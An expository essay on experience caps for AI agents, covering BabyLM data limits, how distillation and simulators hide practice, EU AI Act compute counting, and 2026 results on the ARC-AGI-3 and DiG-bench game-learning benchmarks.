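BabyLM, a challenge for language models that began in 2023, limits training data based on how many words children encounter. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which covers the first edition, children are exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. The organisers rounded this up to 100 million. Models may train on up to that many words in the Strict track and up to 10 million in the Strict-Small track. Commercial models typically train on trillions of words, and a child hearing 7 million a year would need about 143,000 years to reach one trillion.

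*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the challenge as having both engineering and scientific aims. Methods that work with little text might make large models cheaper to train, and a model trained on a child's amount of input is a better test of what a child could learn from it. The training text resembled a child's input more in amount than in content. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) notes that only 39% of the first edition's text was developmentally plausible.

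On the contest's language tests, the best entries in the first edition beat some models trained on trillions of words. But the cap limited only the size of the text, not how many times a model could train on it. In *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), Hu, Mueller and colleagues found that entries trained with more computation tended to score higher, much as extra updates had helped on Atari. For 2025 the organisers added a limit of ten passes over the text. A Strict model can still process a billion words in total, which is about 143 years of input for a child who hears 7 million words a year.

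The kind of text also affects what a model learns. *BabyBabelLM*, which collects similar corpora in 45 languages, cites an experiment with different selections from a German corpus. Models learned syntax better from complex constructions and words better from fragments.

### Whether capped agents behave like people

A mean score near 100% of the human level on Atari can come from play that isn't human-like. An agent that scores 0%, 10%, 30% and 400% of the human level in four games has a mean of 110%. Real scores are also uneven. In the game Private Eye, the human tester scored 69,571 and a random player scores about 27. *Importance of using appropriate baselines* compared four agents under the cap, and they scored between 0 and 100 in this game. An agent trained under a cap can therefore be far better than people at one game and very poor at another.

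Final scores are also a poor guide to how an agent explores or what it gets wrong. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) compared people on 90 Atari-style games with an agent that starts with general ideas about objects, causes and goals. This agent learned about as fast as people did and explored in similar ways, whereas a standard deep-learning agent needed far more practice. The theory-based agent had some help, because it received a description of the objects on the screen and didn't have to find them in the pixels. The comparison also focused more on how players learn than on the mistakes they still make afterwards. Even so, it suggests that the human-like learning came from what was built into the agent, not from the cap on practice.

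Starting assumptions matter more under a cap on practice because the learner has less data to outweigh them. Suppose a learner begins with a guess that it gives the same weight as 100 observations. After $n$ real observations, the guess has a weight of 100/(100 + $n$) in its estimate, which is 91% after 10 observations but only 1% after 10,000. A learner with little data therefore behaves largely according to its designer's assumptions, which may not match those of a human.

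*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) objects to BabyLM-style training because, with a realistic amount of text, a model's design, training algorithm and starting point dominate what it learns, and those choices would need separate justification as a model of human thinking. It also points out that a corpus of what children hear is an odd basis for predicting how adults process language.

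Researchers test that kind of prediction with reading times, because people tend to slow down at surprising words. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave it, so a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler (2023) found that the surprisal of one common type of language model matched human reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, and that the match got worse with more training. Two billion tokens is very roughly 1.5 billion words, or 15 times the Strict cap. Limiting the amount of text may therefore make a model more human-like, but the best limit for matching reading times is well above what a child hears.

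Models also differ from children in what predicts when they learn a word. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2022), Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen compared the order in which models and children learn more than 600 common words. Word frequency mattered much more for the models, and concreteness had a very different effect on them. These weren't BabyLM models, but a smaller corpus would do little to fix this, because a model trained on it would read the word "ball" less often but still never play with one.

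Early versions of the chess engine Leela played worse than the trained ones and also matched fewer human moves, which is further evidence that less practice does not by itself make an agent more human-like. Caps on practice are useful for showing which methods learn quickly. But for human-like behaviour, the type of experience and the learner's assumptions seem to matter more than the total amount of practice.

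### What the count has to include

Suppose a developer reports that a chess network learned from ten games. The ledger below is invented, but each entry corresponds to a common practice.

| Source of experience | Games added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| One of 50 parallel copies | 10 | 10 |
| The other 49 copies | 490 | 500 |
| Play inside a learned simulator | 20,000 | 20,500 |
| Nine discarded training runs | 4,500 | 25,000 |
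| Human games used for pretraining | 100,000 | 125,000 |
| Self-play by the teacher that labelled the moves | 10,000,000 | 10,125,000 |

The total practice should clearly include the other copies' play, because all 50 copies send their experience to the same network. AlphaStar played about 200 years of StarCraft within weeks by running games in parallel. The total should also include pretraining, since the network starts with what it learned from those human games.

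Simulated games are harder to classify. Someone who wants to spare a real robot from wear can reasonably leave them out of the count, but someone who wants to limit practice can't, because an agent can improve a great deal in a simulator. People also rehearse in their heads, but they don't imagine 152 moves for every one they make. BabyLM has a related exemption for text written by a model trained only on a BabyLM corpus. Such text brings in no outside information, but training on it is still extra practice.

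The five Generals.io runs with identical settings differed by about 1,000 rating points after the same practice, so a developer who trains ten agents and keeps the best one gains an advantage that that agent's own training history doesn't show. But a chess champion is also the best of a great many people who took up the game. It seems fair to leave out the discarded runs when comparing an agent with champions, but not when comparing it with a typical player.

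The teacher is the largest item in a count of an agent's practice, and the easiest to miss. In distillation, a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs, which can include its probability for each move and its estimate of who will win. Telling a 52% move from a 50% one takes about 10,000 games, but a teacher that has played them can pass on the result as two numbers. If it labels 40 positions in each of the student's 500 games, the student receives 20,000 such judgments. The student won't learn everything the teacher has learned, and it may copy the teacher's mistakes, but it can gain skill that it could not have gained from 500 games alone.

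A recent Atari study shows how this can happen. In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) trained simulators on 100,000 recorded actions per game, the usual amount. The recordings came from expert agents that had learned over hundreds of millions of interactions. The share of random actions fell during recording, and by Kim's formula the experts chose about 91% of the actions overall. Kim used experts because a random player never reaches the later stages of games such as Frostbite.

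New agents then practised entirely inside the simulators, for as many steps as the experts had taken in the real games. The median agent reached 77% of its expert's score, with random play counted as zero. Kim was studying the effect of model size and discloses where the data came from. But counting only recorded actions would give these agents two hours of experience per game, the same as an agent that had to reach the later stages on its own.

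BabyLM also has a track in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one. The number of words exchanged may be within what a child encounters growing up, but the larger model can have been trained on far more.

### How the EU counts synthetic data

Regulators have faced much the same accounting problem, though with computation in place of experience. Under the EU's AI Act, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers then need to know which operations count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give these answers:

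| Computation | Counts towards the total? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's own parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that isn't public | Yes, including discarded samples |
| Earlier training of weights that the model starts from or absorbs | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Failed experiments that only teach the developers something | No |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | No |

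If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count toward the practice limit, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten.

For self-play, a total that left out data generation would be almost meaningless. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, estimates that AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind Go program that learned without human games, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to generate each move and 10¹¹ to learn from it, so counting only the learning would miss 99.8% of the operations.

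However, the guidelines don't count the computation used to train the teacher, which is the largest part of the total in the chess example. If the teacher took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and the student's own training and private data took 10²⁴, the student's total is 10²⁴, well below the threshold. One practical reason for this is that, as Erben and colleagues note, it is hard to work out how much of an auxiliary model's training shows up in the quality of the data it produces. Another is that a teacher can have thousands of students, and adding its full training computation to each student's total would count the same computation thousands of times.

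Despite the exemption, a company's own distilled student might share its teacher's obligations. The Commission treats a provider's further development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation as one of the techniques that blur the boundary between models.

These rules are designed to identify powerful models, so they would not apply to a model that only plays chess or video games, however much it practised. The rules' exemption for teachers would defeat the purpose of an experience cap, because a developer could meet almost any cap by training a teacher without limits and distilling it into another model.

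### Counting human experience the same way

If we count everything that shaped a network, we should do the same for people. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019) that much animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning during life. A newborn animal starts with wiring that evolution selected over hundreds of millions of years. On this view, part of a network's training corresponds to evolution, so comparing all of it with one childhood is misleading.

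Evolution couldn't have passed on a finished policy in full detail, though. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits, from 3 billion letters at 2 bits each. In a brain with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections, specifying the target of each connection would take about 37 bits, or 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits in total, around 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this limit a genomic bottleneck. The genome has to encode compact rules for building a brain that already does some things and learns others quickly. A developer who copies a pretrained network doesn't face this bottleneck, because the copy includes every learned connection.

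People also learn from other people's practice. A beginner who memorises a chess opening in an afternoon benefits from centuries of games, and some opening theory now comes from engines.

Go professionals seem to have learned from machines in the same way. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a strong Go program to judge more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The moves became markedly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried new moves more often, and these tended to be better than the new moves of earlier years. The timing doesn't prove that the programs caused all of this, but they are the obvious explanation.

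In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tested whether grandmasters could learn new ideas from DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero. They searched the program for ideas that were rare in human play and kept those that a weaker network could learn from examples. They then showed four leading grandmasters positions illustrating these ideas, along with AlphaZero's moves. All four did better afterwards on new positions of the same kind, though four players are too few to show how large or lasting the effect is. The original AlphaZero had played about 44 million games of chess against itself. If a limit on practice counts a teacher's games towards a student network's total, it must also count AlphaZero's games towards the grandmasters' totals.

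A cap that includes everything inherited would therefore disqualify the people it is meant to model. Counting only personal experience avoids that problem but places no limit on distillation. A reasonable compromise is to count what the learner experienced separately from what it inherited, and to limit how it receives the inheritance. A grandmaster takes in AlphaZero's ideas one position at a time, at the speed of study. A network that learned from books of annotated games at the same rate would have a history somewhat like a modern grandmaster's, even if a machine had written the annotations, whereas a network that copied AlphaZero's probabilities for a billion positions would not.

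An account of people's prior knowledge would never be complete, since nobody can list everything an adult new to Minecraft already knows about trees, tools and digging. Chollet's proposal to control for prior knowledge has the same problem. A cap on practice can match people in one specified respect, as BabyLM roughly does for the number of words a child hears. But nobody can measure human experience as a whole, so there is no basis for calling any cap a human amount of experience in general.

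### Checking that a developer kept to the cap

Most evidence about training is in the developer's records, but a checker can test whether those records are consistent. Erben and colleagues suggest estimating the computation twice, once from the hardware and hours, and once from the model's design and the amount of data. Across 23 estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The Commission allows an error of 30%.

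The same approach could check a reported number of games. If each self-play move costs 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, a million moves should take 5.4 × 10¹⁹. If the machines did ten times that many, the developer has to explain the rest. The method won't find small discrepancies or practice on computers the developer left out of the records. For undeclared training, Erben and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers, requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, and investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared computation. That last check might also expose a hidden teacher, though a very efficient new training method would look the same at first.

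Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to enforce EU rules by evaluating general-purpose models and fining their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

Retraining, as in MineRL, is a stronger check than inspecting records. If the organisers run the code themselves, with no pretrained files and a fixed number of frames, they know what the agent learned from. They have ruled out a hidden teacher, unless someone has written its knowledge into the program, but they still don't know how many failed experiments went into the code.

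Retraining is also expensive. Retraining all 513 submissions from 2020 for the full four days each would have taken up to 2,052 GPU-days, or more than five and a half years on one GPU. The organisers therefore ran only a short test of the training code in the first round and saved full retraining for the second, with sponsors paying for the computing. One repeat may not be enough, because chance can greatly affect the result, as it did in Generals.io. A checker would have to retrain the agent several times to judge whether its skill is plausible under the cap.

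The amount an agent practises can be a poor guide to how much computation its training takes. Repeating the 63 years of driving in spiced self-play would take about 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Repeating AlphaStar's league would take 44 days on DeepMind's machines.

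## Testing how fast a trained agent learns something new

To find out how an agent learned during training, an outsider has to rely on the developer's records or pay to retrain it. Many agents also continue to learn after training, within a single run. This learning is much easier to observe, because a tester can give the agent a game it has never seen and watch it learn.

### Learning without new weights

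A policy takes into account everything the agent has observed so far, so an agent can improve during a run without any update to its network. In the kind of game that Centaur did poorly on, one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%. Suppose a player who doesn't know which is which follows a fixed rule of staying after a win and switching after a loss. The first choice is a guess, so it wins half the time. A win makes it 80% likely that the player has found the better machine, and a loss makes it 80% likely that the other one is better. The player therefore wins on the second turn with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. A rule that uses all the results so far, not just the last one, gets closer to 80% as the game goes on.

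Training can produce a rule like this if the training games vary enough. If the left machine paid best in every training game, the policy with the highest reward would always play left, and it would learn nothing in a new game where the right machine was better. When the better machine changes from game to game, the best policy chooses based on the results of earlier plays in the same game. Researchers use the term meta-learning for this process, in which slow learning across many training games changes the weights and the resulting policy can then learn quickly within each new game.

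Because the policy itself does the fast learning, that learning can also count as part of how the agent behaves. AlphaStar did not learn from one ladder game to the next, but it could respond to what it had seen of an opponent earlier in the same game. A language model can adapt much more by rereading a long record of its own attempts. A cap on practice before deployment doesn't limit this kind of learning, and a tester can measure that learning without training records.

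### Unfamiliar games without instructions

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence, measures how efficiently an agent learns within a run. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by Chollet and Mike Knoop, released it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The benchmark consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal.

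Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The game waits for the player's next action, so reflexes don't matter. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act with a purpose.

To set a human standard, ARC Prize paid members of the public in San Francisco to play games they had never seen. About ten people usually tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them finished it. According to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline for each level was at first the number of actions the second-best player took. But in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the lowest possible count out of reach. ARC Prize therefore changed the baseline to the median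 count among players who completed the level, using the higher of the two middle counts when the number of players is even.

This median leaves out everyone who got stuck. Across the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and in one game only 2 of 14 people reached the end. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that for each game, at least one person could solve it. A typical person who tried all of them would probably score well below 100%.

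If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the agent's score for that level is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it takes 100 actions, it scores 1%, and if it never completes the level, it scores 0. Squaring the ratio penalises agents that try everything until something works. The formula printed in the paper caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow a score of 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation both set the maximum at 115%.

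Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, an agent that completes the first $k$ of them scores

$$E=\min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

and its total is the average over all games. An agent that completes four levels out of five can therefore score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays. ARC Prize writes that a total of 100% means the agent was at least as efficient as the human baseline on every level, but this isn't quite right. An agent that earns 115% on the first four levels can take almost 20% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100% for the game.

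### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March, the best model it tested scored 0.5%. The later scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results* and, for GPT-6 Astra, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The dates are the ones ARC Prize lists for the models.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on private games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 and Grok-4.20 | 0.1–0.5% |
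| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% |

Astra has two scores because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information between a model and the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, the provider adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning between actions and condenses long histories. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

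Memory makes such a difference because a model that learns without changing its weights has to keep what it has learned in its working record, and it loses some of that learning if the harness discards part of the record. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once its harness retained its reasoning and condensed the history. The old harness had deleted the earliest part of long records, where a player works out what the controls do. Across the public games, the changes raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to the technology site Noqta.

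The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that an assembled system, not the model alone, earned the 99.9%, and argues that 62.7% is the fair figure to compare with Sol's 7.8%. That is right for comparing the two models, but allowing the adapter seems fairer when comparing a model with people, because the human players could remember their reasoning between moves. The Decoder reported that Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but rules out software built for the benchmark. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, GPT-6.2's perfect score also depended on the adapter.

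The March scores may be a little too low for a similar reason. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt that told models they could carry notes forward, but the foundation did not retest the six models it had already scored. Opus 4.8 still scored only 1.5% with the new prompt, so the prompt can't explain much of the later rise.

ARC Prize also found that, with the adapter and the highest reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. Leading models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected even successful agents to need more exploration than people.

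These results weaken one of the main arguments for judging an agent by its training history, which is that agents like DQN learn far more slowly than people. Astra's training was also nothing like a human life, but it learned unfamiliar games in about half as many actions as people typically needed. A researcher who wants a model of human learning should still be wary of Astra, because it learned too quickly and hardly ever got stuck, neither of which lowers an agent's score.

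### The same test in text

Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) suspected that some of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 came from seeing the grid, not from working out the rules. Their *DiG-bench* presents 70 games written as short strings of characters. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Players have to discover the rules and the goal with a limited number of steps and lives. Many games also have a "creative mode", where players can experiment without using up the steps allowed for the level. Most records of play fit within a model's working memory, so the model can learn without changing its weights.

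At least one person won each game on a first attempt. Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, the most of any model that played them all. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, but it won 69 when the researchers told it the rules. It could evidently play the games well and had trouble only with discovering the rules.

On levels that both people and Gemini completed, people took 49 steps on average and Gemini took 46, a difference small enough to be chance. ARC Prize found the same pattern with Astra, a much stronger model. But the comparison leaves out the levels Gemini failed to complete, where it may have been learning slowly or not at all. The people were also not a typical sample, since many were recruited through academic contacts and puzzle-solving communities. The researchers recorded their play only to show that each game could be won.

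Battleday and colleagues then rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as text. Gemini, which had scored 0.4% on the original benchmark, completed every level of all five. It averaged 29 steps per level against 47 for people, though the medians were nearly equal, at 24 and 23. The text versions couldn't reproduce the spatial part of some puzzles, so they may have been easier than the originals.

ARC Prize had argued that neither seeing the grid nor the format of the test was holding models back, citing Opus 4.6's rise from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game when it used a harness from researchers at Duke University. But that harness let the model run code on the record of its game, which could have helped it read the grid as well as plan. Both explanations may be partly right. Either way, the launch scores were a poor measure of how quickly the models could learn when given the game in a form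 that suited them.

### Thinking that costs no actions

Both benchmarks count only moves in the game, not the thinking between them. In ARC-AGI-3, a model can reason for as long as its budget allows, or run a search, without using an action.

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a harness that makes full use of this. The model writes a program that predicts what each action will do, and the harness checks the program against everything that has happened so far. The model then searches for a plan inside the program and carries it out one action at a time. If a prediction is wrong, the harness stops the plan and the model revises its program.

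With this harness, Claude Fable 5 completed all 25 public games using 57% as many actions as the human baseline. It scored 99.2%, compared with 58.7% in Anthropic's ordinary coding tool. To see what planning contributed, Zeng and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games with and without the search tools. Removing them lowered its score from 72.9% to 59.2%. On one level, Opus took 65 actions with the tools and 233 without them. Its program in the run without the tools had correctly predicted every move before that level, so the difference came from computation rather than greater knowledge of the game.

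SimPLe's simulated practice similarly did not count toward the Atari cap. ARC Prize's volunteers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, and a program can search far more possibilities than a person can consider.

Computing also costs money. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while the human players received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. ARC Prize publishes the cost next to the score so that readers can weigh the two. Counting actions is the right measure for a robot that could break something with every wrong move, but it leaves out too much of the process to support a claim that an agent learns as people do.

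### How new the games are

A low action count can also come from earlier practice on similar games. Suppose a player has to find out which of 16 equally likely rules a game follows, and each experiment rules out half of the remaining rules. The player needs four experiments. A second player, who has learned from hundreds of similar games that only two of the rules ever occur, needs only one. The second player takes a quarter as many actions, even though both reason equally well from what they observe.

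Chollet's argument about skill also applies to learning. If an agent has had unlimited practice at learning puzzle games, learning a new one quickly is weaker evidence that it could learn something else.

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 knew about this problem and took several precautions:

- **Private games.** Official scores come from games that the public can't see. They are harder than the 25 public ones, with limited overlap in how they work. The foundation never reports public-game scores on its official leaderboard, because a program that replays human solutions gets 100%.
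- **A test for repetition.** If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions put together, the designers treated the games as too similar.
- **Protection against luck.** A player who acts at random should complete a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.
- **A limit on attempts.** The testers stop an agent that uses five times the human median on a level. This is an experience cap within the run, and unlike a cap on training, the testers can enforce it themselves.
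- **No special preparation.** The official leaderboard excludes systems built for the benchmark, as far as the foundation can tell.

The last rule is the hardest to enforce because ARC Prize doesn't control what companies train their models on. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how a developer could get around private test sets by generating millions of similar tasks and training on the solutions. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. While solving a task from the second one, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's code for colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

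Critics raised the same suspicion about Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model improved far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning said these results are consistent with the model having been trained on data from the same genre.

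Greg Kamradt, a researcher behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result could be an isolated setback. He added that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made broader, though smaller, gains on Witness. A few games can't settle the question, and neither the critics nor ARC Prize could inspect the training data.

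Special preparation can clearly help. Faisal reported that Tufa Labs scored 72.56% to win the foundation's 2026 competition for systems built to play these games. Its entry can run offline. The winning score is higher than Astra's with the standard harness, although competition entries play a different private set of games.

Learning a new game still counts as learning when the agent has practised similar ones. In the slot-machine example, varied practice produces a policy that can learn. Battleday and colleagues suspect that something like this happened to language models. Developers now train them in a vast range of simulated tasks, so a new short game may lie between games they have already practised. People also come to the test with years of experience with games, tools and puzzles. An agent that has never seen a particular game still has to find out how it works, and the best agents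 can do this in few actions on the private games.

It is much less certain how far the ability extends beyond such games. The rules in ARC-AGI-3 involve no chance, every level has a definite end, and most of the games are short. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence. Zeng and colleagues provide some evidence from longer tasks. They report that Astra with their harness matched the median of the top 50 human players on MazeBench, where knowledge has to remain useful over tens of thousands of actions.

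A model also loses what it learns in a run unless someone saves its notes or trains it on them. A person who worked out one of the games in San Francisco could come back a week later and remember how to play. ARC-AGI-3 can't measure this difference because it tests only the first encounter with each game.
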